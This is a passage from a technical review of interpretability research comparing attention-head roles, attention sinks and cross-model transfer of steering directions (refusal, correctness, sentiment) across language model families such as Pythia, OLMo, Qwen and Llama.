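Ratios are a poor way to compare these results because they become huge when the effect of random heads is close to zero. OLMoE's name-movers have 34 times the effect of random heads, compared with 4.8 times for OLMo's S-inhibition heads. But the gap between selected and random heads is only about 18 points in OLMoE, compared with 25 in OLMo.

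Both of those results are clearly distinguishable from the random average, at about three standard deviations away, but the 17-point drop for OLMo's name-movers is not, at less than one. The previous-token heads have the largest effect on this task, but Xu doesn't report the better control, ten random draws, for them.

### Four tasks and twelve combinations

Xu repeated the experiment on three more tasks. In the first, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In the second, it has to give the next item in a series of days, months or numbers. In the third, the prompt states where two people live, and the model has to recall one person's city.

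For each task, Xu also selected heads that attend to the part of the prompt that should matter, such as the starting year. The table lists the most important heads in each case and the change in accuracy:

| Task | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Previous-token, −82 | S-inhibition, −32 | Name-mover, −18 |
| Later year | Task-specific, −69 | No clear effect on accuracy | Previous-token, −6 |
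| Next in series | Task-specific, −38 | Task-specific, −81 | Previous-token, −58 |
| City | Task-specific, −16 (after filtering) | Previous-token, −32 | Previous-token, −38 |

Xu concludes that no two of the twelve combinations share a main cause with a similar effect size. This conclusion depends mostly on the effect-size condition, because previous-token heads are the main cause in five of the twelve, including three of OLMoE's four tasks. On the city task, they are the main cause in both OLMo and OLMoE. Ablating them lowers accuracy from 79% to 47% in OLMo and from 91% to 53% in OLMoE. Both models lose about 41% of their original accuracy, so it is hard to see why these two combinations should count as different.

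Some of the other entries are also less certain than they look. On the later-year task, ablating OLMoE's previous-token heads causes a drop of 6.0 points, compared with 4.6 for the task-specific heads. That difference is small, the two sets are different sizes (eight heads in one and five in the other), and the order reverses if we use the margin. OLMo's 81-point drop on series comes from ablating five heads in the first layer, where ablating any five heads causes an average drop of 58 points.

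On the city task, ablating the five heads that Xu first selected in Pythia raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of these heads attend mainly to the first token of the text. After Xu excluded such heads, ablating the new top five reduced accuracy by 16 points. Two of the original five also belong to the S-inhibition set that Pythia needs for the indirect object task, so the same head may help with one task and interfere with another.

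Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models rely on previous-token heads as a general foundation. This is a hypothesis to test on other models such as Mixtral, because the study includes only one mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE, and the result on one of the three supporting tasks is nearly a tie.

### What could cause the differences

Pythia and OLMo differ in training data, design and tokenizer, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these made Pythia depend on previous-token heads. OLMo and OLMoE are more alike, but Xu describes OLMo's data only as aligned with OLMoE's and lists separate tokenizers for them, so comparing them may not isolate the effect of using experts either.

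Chance is another possible explanation, because Xu tested only one trained copy of each model. In a companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), Xu trained a small 128-head model six times, each from a different random seed. The training text mixed children's stories with a memory task in which the model had to repeat a code word from earlier in the text.

All six copies learned the memory task, but each relied on a different set of heads. In one, ablating four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while ablating all 32 heads in the last two layers made almost no difference. In another, ablating the heads in the same four positions cut accuracy from 53% to 25%, and ablating four heads in the last two layers instead cut it to 27%. The second copy therefore also relied on late layers that the first hardly needed. We don't know whether a new seed can also change which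 type of head matters most.

Changing the training data late in training seems to have less effect. When a 124-million-parameter model was switched from one collection of web pages to another, the same five heads still met the threshold for induction heads. Both collections were English web text, and the heads had already formed, so this is weak evidence about models trained on different data from the start.

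### The GPT-2 baseline

Xu reports that GPT-2 small can't do the indirect object task. In Xu's tests, its accuracy was 13%, and it scored the right name above the wrong one on only 57% of prompts. This contradicts the original study, in which Wang and colleagues found that it did so on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

Prompt wording is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tested GPT-2 small on 300 prompts of their own and counted an answer as right only if the model produced the correct name. The model scored 79.7%, but it failed on 93% of prompts whose object was "the keys", compared with 7.5% of the others.

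Xu more likely tested a different model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* lists its "GPT-2 124M" as a reproduction trained with the nanoGPT code on a web collection called FineWeb. It has the same design as OpenAI's GPT-2 small but was trained separately on different data.

This doesn't affect the results for the three larger models, but it undermines Xu's claim that reliable performance first appears at about a billion parameters. It also means Xu missed a chance to test whether selecting heads by attention pattern finds the right ones, since the original GPT-2 small is the one model whose circuit researchers know well.

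Xu also describes name-movers as the main cause in GPT-2 small. That seems wrong by the standard applied to the other models, because ablating all three reduced the margin by only 5%.

### Head roles within and across families

Within a model family, the roles that heads play are more consistent than which heads play them. In the Pythia models that Tigges and colleagues studied, name-movers, copy-suppression heads and S-inhibition heads contributed at every size, and every model except the smallest also used duplicate-token heads. Individual heads changed roles even within one training run. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion, while the model's overall method stayed the same.

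*Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models that process images and text. In two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, head roles were distributed similarly across layers, but the smaller model had fewer specialized heads.

Heads that do the same task mostly sit at different positions in different model families. *LEMON* (2026) compared Llama-2-7B with Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, while they processed the same hallucinated word. The attention values of heads with the same layer and index had a correlation of only 0.04. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found a partial exception in a few heads whose ablation harms almost every task. These heads sit in similar places in the first two layers of all the Llama models it tested and two Qwen models.

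Attention heads can play the same role in different models even when they are in different layers. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added an artificial signal to a model's activations at one of ten marked tokens and asked the model which token they had changed. In Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, one group of heads affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which token it named. Those later heads were in layer 24 of Qwen, layer 17 of Llama and layer 29 of Gemma.

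Zou and colleagues chose the later heads by their effect on the answer, which is stronger evidence of a shared role than a similar attention pattern would be. When they redirected these heads to a different token, each model output that token more often than any other, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

How separate the roles are may depend on the family. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, trained a classifier to find heads for eight functions, including retrieving information from the prompt and recalling stored knowledge. They then suppressed those heads and counted how many recall answers stayed close to the original:

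| Heads suppressed | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84% | 54% |
| Retrieval | 33% | 58% |
| Recall | 38% | 30% |

In Qwen, only the recall heads were important for recall. In Llama, suppressing the retrieval heads impaired recall at least as much as suppressing the recall heads did, so the heads labeled "retrieval heads" seem to have a broader role there.

### Propositional logic in Qwen3, Mistral and Llama

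The most detailed comparison of head roles across families uses short logic problems. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave four models prompts such as "A is True, B is False, (A and B) is". They sorted the important heads into three roles:

- Splitting heads, mostly in early layers, attend to the commas between statements.
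- Transmission heads, mostly in middle layers, move information towards the end of each statement.
- Fact-retrieval heads, mostly in middle and late layers, attend from the question or expression back to the words "True" and "False".

All four models had heads of each type, partly because the method gives every important head whichever of the three labels fits best. An earlier study by Hong and colleagues divided the heads of one of these models, Mistral 7B, into four types, so the number of types depends partly on how researchers sort the heads.

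The ablation evidence for these roles is strongest in Qwen3. When the facts came first in the prompt, ablating eight fact-retrieval heads in Qwen3-14B reduced the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.24. Ablating eight transmission heads reduced it by 0.34, while ablating random heads had almost no effect. In Mistral, ablating random heads also did serious damage. Llama's accuracy started at only 60% and fell to about 55% whichever role Chen and colleagues ablated, so the test can't distinguish between its roles.

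The families also differed in which part of the prompt most affected the answer. Chen and colleagues changed one fact in a prompt so that the answer flipped, then restored the original activation at one token and layer at a time. In Qwen3, restoring the "True" or "False" of the changed fact had a strong effect. In Llama, the end of the question mattered much more, and Mistral was in between.

The head counts partly fit this scale. When the facts come first, fact-retrieval heads make up 47% of the classified heads in Qwen3-8B, 31% in Mistral and 30% in Llama. This separates Qwen3 from the other two, but puts Mistral close to Llama rather than in the middle.

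Differences in the prompts could explain some of the contrast. Chen and colleagues analysed only the pairs that a model answered correctly both before and after the fact changed. With the facts first, Qwen3-8B got about 75% of pairs right, Llama 38% and Mistral 35%. Random guessing would get 25% right, so the Llama and Mistral samples may include many lucky guesses as well as easier problems. Repeating the comparison on problems that all four models solve reliably would show whether the scale reflects the models or the prompts.

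## Attention to the first token: a shared pattern with different causes

On the city task, four of the five heads that Xu first selected in Pythia attend mainly to the first token of the text. In most language models, many heads give the first token a large share of their attention whatever word it is, a pattern called an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues in which a model with 15 billion parameters gave the first token 46.7% of its attention on average, and 83% in one layer. A pattern that large can dominate any comparison of attention between models.

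### Why heads attend to a token they don't use

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, even when none of the tokens is relevant. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng et al., 2026) describes the sink as a way around this constraint. The head gives most of its weight to a token whose value vector is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

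Suppose a head is processing the third token, and the three tokens so far have the values 0, 4 and 2. If all three have a score of 0, each gets a third of the weight, and the head's output is (0 + 4 + 2)/3 = 2, even though none of the tokens is relevant. If the first token has a score of 4 instead, the weights become 0.965, 0.018 and 0.018, and the output falls to about 0.11.

In general, if the sink's value is zero, the output is

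output = (1 − A_sink) × Σ Ãⱼ vⱼ, with Ãⱼ = Aⱼ / (1 − A_sink)

The sum covers every token except the sink, and Ãⱼ is token j's share of the remaining weight. In the example, the output is 0.035 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2), which again gives 0.11. The factor 1 − A_sink lets the head scale its output differently for each token.

To test this account, Fu and colleagues set the first token's value to zero in two Qwen3 models, either in every head or only in heads that gave the sink more than 75% of their attention:

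| Heads changed | Qwen3-8B: average of nine tests | Qwen3-8B: MMLU | Qwen3-14B: average of nine tests | Qwen3-14B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4 | 75.4 | 66.9 | 79.1 |
| Strong sinks only | 70.4 | 75.5 | 67.1 | 79.1 |
| All | 64.1 | 50.3 | 65.9 | 74.7 |

The account fits the heads with strong sinks very well. Changing every head, however, lowers the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 75 to 50. Fu and colleagues also call this loss negligible, but it is large. Some heads in Qwen3-8B evidently get something useful from the first token.

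### How the sink forms in GPT-2

The account above explains what purpose a sink could serve, but not how a model directs attention to the first token. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces that mechanism in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2.

GPT-2 adds a learned constant, the query bias b_Q, to every query. When the head multiplies a query by the key of token j, one part of the resulting score is

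Δⱼ = b_Q · (xⱼ W_K)

Here xⱼ is the vector for token j, and W_K is the key projection, the matrix that turns it into a key. Δⱼ doesn't depend on which token is attending, so a large value for the first token attracts attention from every later token. Three components together make it large:

- The query bias, which is the same for every token.
- The first layer's MLP, which transforms the position encoding (a learned vector that GPT-2 adds at each position). For the first position, the result has huge values in three of the 768 coordinates.
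- The key projection, which combines with the query bias to give those same coordinates especially large weights.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this on 100 film-review sentences, 100 maths problems and 100 coding problems, all cut to 40 tokens. They measured how much attention the tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first token, averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11:

| Intervention | Attention to the first token |
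|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Remove the query bias | 25.1% |
| Give the first token the second position's encoding | 1.7% |
| Swap the MLP-processed encodings of positions 1 and 2 | 3.5% |
| Swap the raw encodings instead | 55.7% |
| Remove the first token's word embedding | 56.1% |
| Skip all MLPs | 28.3% |
| Remove all position encodings | 9.9% |
| Zero the key projection at the three large coordinates | 36.7% |
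| Zero it at three random coordinates | 56.3% |

The attention sink depends on the token's position and hardly at all on which word is there. The controls that leave the proposed pathway intact also leave the sink intact, which is good causal evidence for that pathway.

However, the three components don't account for the whole sink. If the tokens in the second half spread their attention evenly, the first token would get about 3.4% of it. Without the query bias, the first token still gets seven times that share, and Ran-Milo and colleagues accept that other pathways contribute. They also pooled the three kinds of text, so their averages don't show whether the mechanism is equally strong in prose and code.

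### Whether one mechanism could explain every sink

Ran-Milo and colleagues also argue that sinks arise through different circuits in different models, because no single component of the GPT-2 circuit is necessary. Many models without a query bias still have sinks. Other researchers have found them in transformers without MLPs and in transformers without position encodings.

This does show that the GPT-2 circuit is not universal. If a circuit needs a query bias, one model with a sink but no query bias is enough to show that the circuit doesn't explain every sink.

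But the evidence doesn't show that all three components are dispensable. The models without MLPs and those without position encodings both provide evidence about the second component, and none of the examples lacks the third, the structure in the key projection. Every ordinary attention head has a key projection, so a similar structure could be part of every sink.

The circuits could also be the same at a more abstract level. If all the token vectors in a model without a query bias share a constant part, multiplying that part by the query weights adds the same vector to every token's query, just as a bias would. Ran-Milo and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote and limit their claim to the specific parameters they found in GPT-2.

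Llama models have no query bias, so they would be a good test. Researchers could subtract each head's average query from all of its queries and see whether the sink shrinks as it does in GPT-2. If it did, the two families would share an algorithm but implement it with different parameters, much as Pythia and Mamba do when they continue a repeated sequence.

### Two uses for the same attention pattern

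Sinks can also differ in what they do. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses. In one, the head does nothing, as in the three-token example. In the other, the sink token has an ordinary value vector, and the head broadcasts it by adding nearly the same vector to every token.

The attention map looks the same in both cases, so Fesser and colleagues compared the length of the sink's value vector with those of other tokens and measured the effective number of independent directions in the head's output. That number is close to one if every token receives a multiple of the same vector.

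In the image model DINOv2, they found two groups of attention sinks. Sinks in early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while many in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length and outputs that lay roughly along one direction. Setting the sink's value vector to zero made little difference in the first group but changed the model's representations in the second.

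This evidence comes from vision models, where every part of the image can attend to every other part, so a sink can collect information from the whole image before broadcasting it. The first token in a language model can attend only to itself, so it can't collect information about the rest of the text. This makes the do-nothing explanation more likely for first-token sinks. Later tokens can collect information from earlier ones, and Fu and colleagues point out that punctuation marks sometimes attract a lot of attention because they summarize the text before them.

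### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

Some newer models have a built-in alternative to the first token. GPT-OSS adds a learned number for each head to the bottom of the softmax:

Aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (Σ exp(sₘ) + exp(sink))

Here sⱼ is the score of token j. The sink term takes a share of the weight but has no value vector, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, which multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes for each token.

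All three designs can produce almost the same output from the three tokens in the earlier example:

| Design | Weights on the three tokens | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax, first token's score is 4 | 0.965, 0.018, 0.018 | 0.11 |
| Learned sink term of 4, all scores are 0 | 0.017, 0.017, 0.017 | 0.10 |
| Gate of 0.05, all scores are 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.10 |

The first and third heads are both effectively switched off, but someone who compared only their attention weights would conclude that the first focuses on the first token and the third spreads its attention evenly.

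Fu and colleagues therefore compared heads by how active they are. Their importance score is the average of 1 − A_sink for Llama and GPT-OSS, and the average gate for Qwen3-Next. In Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Next-80B, a few heads scored high and many scored very low. When they scored more models from the three families on 500 maths problems, the imbalance was greater in the larger models. Their heatmaps show the same kind of imbalance in each family, but aren't enough to rank the families.

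The imbalance doesn't seem to depend much on the text. In 2-billion-parameter models that Fu and colleagues trained, largely the same heads were active on every dataset. They also cite studies in which removing more than a quarter of a model's heads left its accuracy intact.

The score can miss part of the sink, because a learned sink term doesn't always replace the first token. DeepSeek-V4 has such a term, but its first token still receives substantial attention, which the score would count as useful unless researchers subtracted it. The score also measures how much a head could contribute, not whether the answer depends on it. Pythia's name-mover heads had the expected attention pattern, but ablating them did no harm.

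### How gates change sinks

In the large model that Qiu and colleagues studied, giving each head its own gate reduced attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. A gate shared by all heads reduced it only to 30.1%, which makes sense if different heads need to switch off at different times.

Rizwan and colleagues couldn't reproduce this in models with about a million parameters. Attention to the first token averaged 31.6% without gates and 26.1% with them, but the shares in the three ungated models were 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%, so the difference could easily be chance. The gates were also mostly open, with an average value of 0.69 compared with 0.12 in the large model, so a model can evidently have gates without having learned to close them.

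The training objective had a much clearer effect. When Rizwan and colleagues trained the ungated model to predict only the final answer, instead of the next token at every position, attention to the first token fell to 4.9%, with almost no variation between seeds. Both the objective and the architecture seem to matter, since gates nearly removed the sink in the large model, so the paper's conclusion that the objective produces the sink, not the architecture, is too strong.

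They also saw a possible effect of the training text. The share was 9.5% with 15% random filler and 43.8% with 50% random filler. This could mean heads switch off more often when the text is harder to predict. But they trained only one model on the more predictable text, and the share varied by even more between models trained on identical text.

Heads may still use sinks for other purposes even when there are fewer of them. In Fesser and colleagues' vision models, gates eliminated the do-nothing sinks but increased the number of sinks that broadcast information.

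### Linear attention

Linear attention replaces direct access to earlier tokens with a fixed-size state that the model updates at each token, much as Mamba does. Many recent models, including Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5, are hybrids that mix linear-attention layers with occasional full-attention layers.

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied the huge values that often appear in a few coordinates of a sink token's vector, like the three in GPT-2. In hybrids, these values peaked just before each full-attention layer. When Su and colleagues trained small hybrids with a single full-attention layer at an early, middle or late position, the peak moved with the layer.

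The more full-attention layers a hybrid had, the less the values fell between peaks. In one type of hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters, values between peaks averaged 18% of the peak value when one layer in 12 used full attention, and 78% when one in three did. In an ordinary transformer, the values stay high through most of the middle layers.

The same organization appeared in 12 public models from the Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families. The peaks stayed in the same layers across general prose, scientific papers, maths, Python code and multilingual text, but their size varied. Adding gates to full attention made the peaks much smaller but did not remove them, and Qwen3.5, which has such gates, still shows the pattern. The models also depend on these values, as zeroing the four largest coordinates before each full-attention layer reduced average accuracy by 22–64% across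 six hybrids.

Entropy, the usual measure of how widely a head spreads its attention, is undefined for the linear layers because their weights can be negative and don't form a distribution. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) introduces an extended version that works for both kinds of layer. By this measure, two types of linear attention started with medium entropy compared with softmax attention. The paper suggests this is because they have no softmax to amplify the highest scores. In sliding-window attention, which covers only a fixed number of recent tokens, entropy hardly changed as the text got longer. Both results probably come more from how the layers calculate attention than from what they have learned about the text.

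### One representative head for Llama, about four for Qwen

*ProxyAttn* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives another comparison of heads across families. It speeds up the processing of long texts by skipping blocks that seem unimportant. To rank the blocks with less computation, it averages the queries and keys of several heads into one representative head and calculates attention only for that head. Each original head then calculates its own attention within the highest-ranked blocks, and heads that spread their attention widely get more blocks.

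In Llama 3.1 8B, one representative was enough for all 32 heads. On RULER, a set of long-text tasks, the model scored 78.3 with texts of 128,000 tokens, compared with 77.0 with full attention. Qwen2.5-7B needed about four representatives and scored 77.1, compared with 78.9 with full attention.

When Wang and colleagues removed the sink tokens in Llama and rescaled the remaining weights, different heads still gave high weight to many of the same tokens. The shared sink therefore doesn't fully explain why one head can represent the others. Even heads that read the same blocks aren't interchangeable, since each calculates its own weights and output.

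The difference also doesn't show that Qwen's heads are more varied than Llama's. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads that share only four sets of keys, so four representatives means one for each set, the most the experiment allowed. Wang and colleagues suspect this grouping explains the difference. Comparing Llama and Qwen models with the same grouping would test that.

### Correcting attention maps for sinks

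A sink distorts the two most common summaries of an attention map. One is entropy:

H = −Σ Aⱼ log Aⱼ

In the three-token example, the ordinary head has an entropy of 0.18 and the gated head has 1.10, although they do almost the same thing. If s is the sink's weight, the total splits into two parts:

H = [−s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s)] + (1 − s) × H(Ã)

The part in brackets depends only on the sink's weight. H(Ã) is the entropy of the attention to the other tokens. It is 0.69 for both heads because each splits its remaining attention equally between the second and third tokens.

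The other common summary is attention distance, the average number of tokens between the current token and those it attends to. Suppose a head at token 1,001 gives half its weight to the first token and half to token 1,000. Its average distance is about 500 tokens, but if the first token's value vector is zero, the head's output comes entirely from the token immediately before the current one.

Researchers can correct for this in four steps:

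1. Identify the sinks in each head. Fu and colleagues suggest looking for tokens that combine a high attention weight with a short value vector. Removing the first token from every head would be simpler, but the MMLU result for Qwen3-8B shows that some heads use it.
2. Add up the weight on the other tokens and multiply it by the gate, if there is one. This measures how far the head is switched on. The three designs in the example score 0.035, 0.035 and 0.033.
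3. Rescale the remaining weights to sum to one, then calculate entropy and distance from those. Averages across heads should give less weight to those that are nearly switched off, because their remaining attention has little effect.
4. Compare texts of the same length, or divide the sink's weight by what an even split would give it. In the small ungated models that Rizwan and colleagues trained, the first token's share fell from 31.6% at 96 tokens to 12.6% at 768. Relative to an even split, it rose from about 30 times to 97 times.

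Comparisons should also use the same kind of text. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, note that attention depends strongly on which part of a text researchers examine. They compare attention in Qwen3-Next and Qwen3-235B to investigate why Qwen3-Next benefits less from longer working sessions. The two models also differ in training data and parameters, so even a corrected difference in attention wouldn't show that linear attention was the cause.

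Matching attention maps would not show that two models use the same mechanism. Researchers would have to intervene in both models, for example by zeroing the sink's value vector to see what it contributes and removing the constant part of the queries to see what creates the sink.

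## Carrying a direction from one model to another: a test on 110 pairs

A practical way to compare two models is to take a direction that works in one, move it into the other and check whether it still works. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a crosscoder to do this with a sycophancy direction, moving it from Llama to Qwen. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) ran the test on a much larger scale in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, and their results are some of the best evidence so far that interpretability findings carry over between models.

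The test covered 11 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model can be the source or the target of a direction, which gives 11 × 10 = 110 ordered pairs.

### Translating a direction with ridge regression

Because two models' residual streams have different coordinates and often different sizes, a direction has to be translated before it can be used in another model. Armstrong and colleagues ran the same prompts through both models and recorded the residual stream at the last token, half or three-quarters of the way through each model. They scaled every activation to length one, then used ridge regression to predict the target's activations from the source's:

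W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

X and Y hold the activations of the source and target models, with one row per prompt and the average subtracted. The penalty λ keeps the entries of W small, so that the map doesn't fit noise. The prompts need no labels.

If δ is a direction in the source, the carried direction is δW. Armstrong and colleagues tested three kinds:

- The refusal direction is a difference of averages, as in the Qwen 1.5 experiment, here between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Adding it should make a model decline harmless requests.
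- The correctness direction comes from 50 multiple-choice questions. It is the activation for the right answer minus the average for the wrong ones, averaged over the questions. To answer a new question, the researchers pick the option whose activation lies furthest along the direction.
- The sentiment probe is the average activation on 50 positive film reviews minus the average on 50 negative ones. It classifies new reviews.

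Only the refusal direction changes what the model writes. The other two read information from its activations.

### Recovery and the random controls

Armstrong and colleagues compared each carried direction with the target's native direction, which they built in the target itself from labelled examples. Their measure is recovery:

R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀)

For refusal, E is the share of harmless prompts that the model declines, and E₀ is that share without steering. Suppose a model declines 2% of harmless prompts without steering, 92% when steered with its native direction, and 47% when steered with a carried one. Recovery is then (47 − 2)/(92 − 2) = 50%.

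For correctness, E is accuracy, and E₀ is the model's accuracy when the researchers choose the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. A useless direction can therefore have a very negative recovery. If a model scores 57% without a direction and 79% with its native one, a direction that does no better than guessing among four options has a recovery of (25 − 57)/(79 − 57) = −145%.

Recovery is meaningful only if the target model's own direction works. Armstrong and colleagues excluded Mistral 7B as a target for refusal because its own direction made it decline only 20% of harmless prompts. They excluded two small models as targets on ARC, a set of school science questions, for a similar reason.

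They also tested three control directions of the same length as the real one: a random direction, a random direction perpendicular to the native one, and a random source direction carried through the map. The last control tests whether passing through the map is enough to give a direction an effect.

### What carried over

The result depended heavily on which prompts Armstrong and colleagues used to fit the map. The general map used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains. Other maps used task prompts, which resemble the text that a direction is meant for: harmful and harmless instructions, questions with candidate answers, or film reviews. These are the average results, with recovery for the first three columns and accuracy for sentiment:

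| Text used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Task prompts only | 101% | 87% | 99% | 88.8% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Grade-school maths only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
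| Control: random direction through the general map | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |
| Control: random direction in the target | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. For sentiment, the native probes averaged 89.5%, and guessing would give 50%.

When the map included task prompts, carried directions worked nearly as well as native ones. In one example, Armstrong and colleagues carried a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.1-70B and asked it to list three jobs related to computer programming. Llama listed the jobs as usual with the general map, but when the map included task prompts, it declined in the same words as it did with its native direction.

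The 102% comes from one steering strength per target, the lowest tested at which the native direction made the model decline at least half of the harmless prompts. It doesn't mean that carried directions are better than native ones. Over the whole range of strengths, the carried direction recovered 95% of the native effect with task prompts and 67% with the general map.

A few task prompts were enough for refusal. With 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts added to the general map, recovery averaged 102%, although the worst of 500 runs reached only 44%. ARC required more prompts. Recovery rose from 43% with ten questions per dataset to 88% with 200.

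### Family and size

With task prompts, refusal recovery averaged 102% both within and across families. Recovery was 101% when a direction was carried from the 1-billion-parameter Llama to the 70-billion-parameter one, and 96% when one was carried from the larger model to the smaller. On TruthfulQA, too, results differed little between same-family and cross-family pairs.

ARC was an exception in that larger source models gave better directions. Recovery from the two smallest models ranged from −25% to 89% across targets, while every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered 86% or more. The smallest Llama's correctness direction doesn't work on ARC even in that model, so there may have been little useful signal to carry to other models.

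Without task prompts, refusal recovery depended more on the target model than on the source model. Average recovery ranged from 12% in Qwen2.5-7B to 81% in Gemma 2 2B. A few more prompts would have removed most of this difference, but someone who tested the general map only on those two targets could easily have concluded that refusal transfers to Gemma and not to Qwen.

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) covers a wider range of model sizes within one family. Vitenko built a direction in Qwen3-1.7B that discourages the model from rechecking its work, then used ridge maps to carry it to Qwen3 models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters. The direction shortened their answers to maths questions by 30–35%, while random directions sent through the same maps lengthened them. However, Vitenko tuned the steering strength for each model, and on competition problems the direction also reduced accuracy by 3 to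 6 points in the larger models.

### The coverage score

A short calculation shows why the map's data matters so much. Suppose the target's activations are a linear function of the source's, apart from noise, so that Y = XA. The native direction is then δA. Putting XA in place of Y in the regression formula gives

W = SA, with S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀX

The carried direction is therefore δSA. It differs from the native direction only because of S, which depends on the map's data and the penalty. Along each main axis of the data, S multiplies the direction by

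s / (s + λ)

Here s is the sum of the squared distances of the source's activations from their mean along that axis. If the activations vary a lot along an axis, the factor is close to one and that part of the direction survives. If they don't vary along it at all, the factor is zero and the map deletes that part. The coverage score is the share of the direction's length that remains:

c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖

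Suppose the source direction is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the map's data varies only along the first axis, and by much more than the penalty, S turns the direction into (3, 0) and the score is 3/5 = 0.6. If the researcher then adds prompts that vary along the second axis, with s equal to nine times the penalty, the second coordinate keeps 9/10 of its value. The result is (3, 3.6), which has length 4.69, so the score rises to about 0.94.

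If the target has the same coordinates as the source, the native direction is also (3, 4). The first carried direction is then 53 degrees away from it, and the second is 3 degrees away.

This explains why the general map recovered only 16% of the ARC gain even though its data included 600 ARC questions. The correctness direction distinguishes right from wrong candidate answers, but the general data contained questions without answers. Data on the same topic isn't enough if the activations don't vary along that direction.

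### How much the score can predict

Across more than 16,000 runs, those with higher coverage scores generally had higher recovery. The rank correlation was about 0.7 for refusal and both sets of questions, but 0.45 for sentiment. For refusal, recovery averaged 99% in runs with a coverage score of at least 0.95 and 4% in runs with a score below 0.8.

But these correlations combine runs whose maps were built from very different data, from grade-school maths to full sets of task prompts. Among refusal runs that all used the general map, the correlation across pairs was only −0.05. The score indicates whether a map has enough relevant data, but not which pairs of models correspond well.

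This limitation follows from the formula, because the score uses the target only to choose the penalty. The direction (3, 4) in the earlier example has a score of 0.6. If the target does not use the second axis, the native direction is (3, 0) and the transfer is perfect. If the target stretches that axis tenfold, the native direction is (3, 40), and the carried direction is 86 degrees away from it.

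For the same reason, no single score threshold works for every direction. The general map has an average score of 0.88 for refusal and recovers 54%, while the map with task prompts has a lower score for ARC, 0.83, but recovers 88%.

To choose between source models, Armstrong and colleagues used another measure that needs no labels. They replaced the target model's activations with those the map predicted and checked how much the target's next-token predictions changed. Choosing the source that changed these predictions least raised the general map's refusal recovery from 54% to 67%. The best source in hindsight would have given 80%.

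### Maps that fail on a new domain

Three of the same researchers had earlier reported much worse results in *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026). They fitted maps for 20 pairs of models on either TruthfulQA or GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. On new questions from the same dataset, the explained variance in the target's activations was 0.34 for the TruthfulQA maps and 0.26 for the GSM8K maps. On the other dataset, it fell to −3.83 and −1.73, where zero would mean doing no better than always predicting that dataset's average activation. The maps failed to transfer between datasets in all 20 pairs, and the researchers concluded that different kinds of reasoning occupy separate parts of the activation space.

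The range of domains in the fitting data explains this result well. In the later study, maps fitted on one of nine domains explained 48% of the variance in that domain but scored −1.94 on the other eight. A single map fitted on all nine explained 47%. When Armstrong and colleagues left one domain out, the score on that domain fell to −0.62. One linear map can therefore work for all nine domains if it is fitted on data from each of them.

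A map can score as low as −3.83 without pointing the wrong way. For example, a map with no coverage of maths would predict the average TruthfulQA activation for every maths problem. If maths activations have an average squared distance of 1 from their own mean, and that mean has a squared distance of 4 from the TruthfulQA mean, the explained variance is 1 − (1 + 4)/1 = −4.

The earlier study may still be right that the domains vary along different directions. The coverage explanation depends on this, because otherwise data from one domain would cover the others.

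### Mapped directions that did no better than random ones

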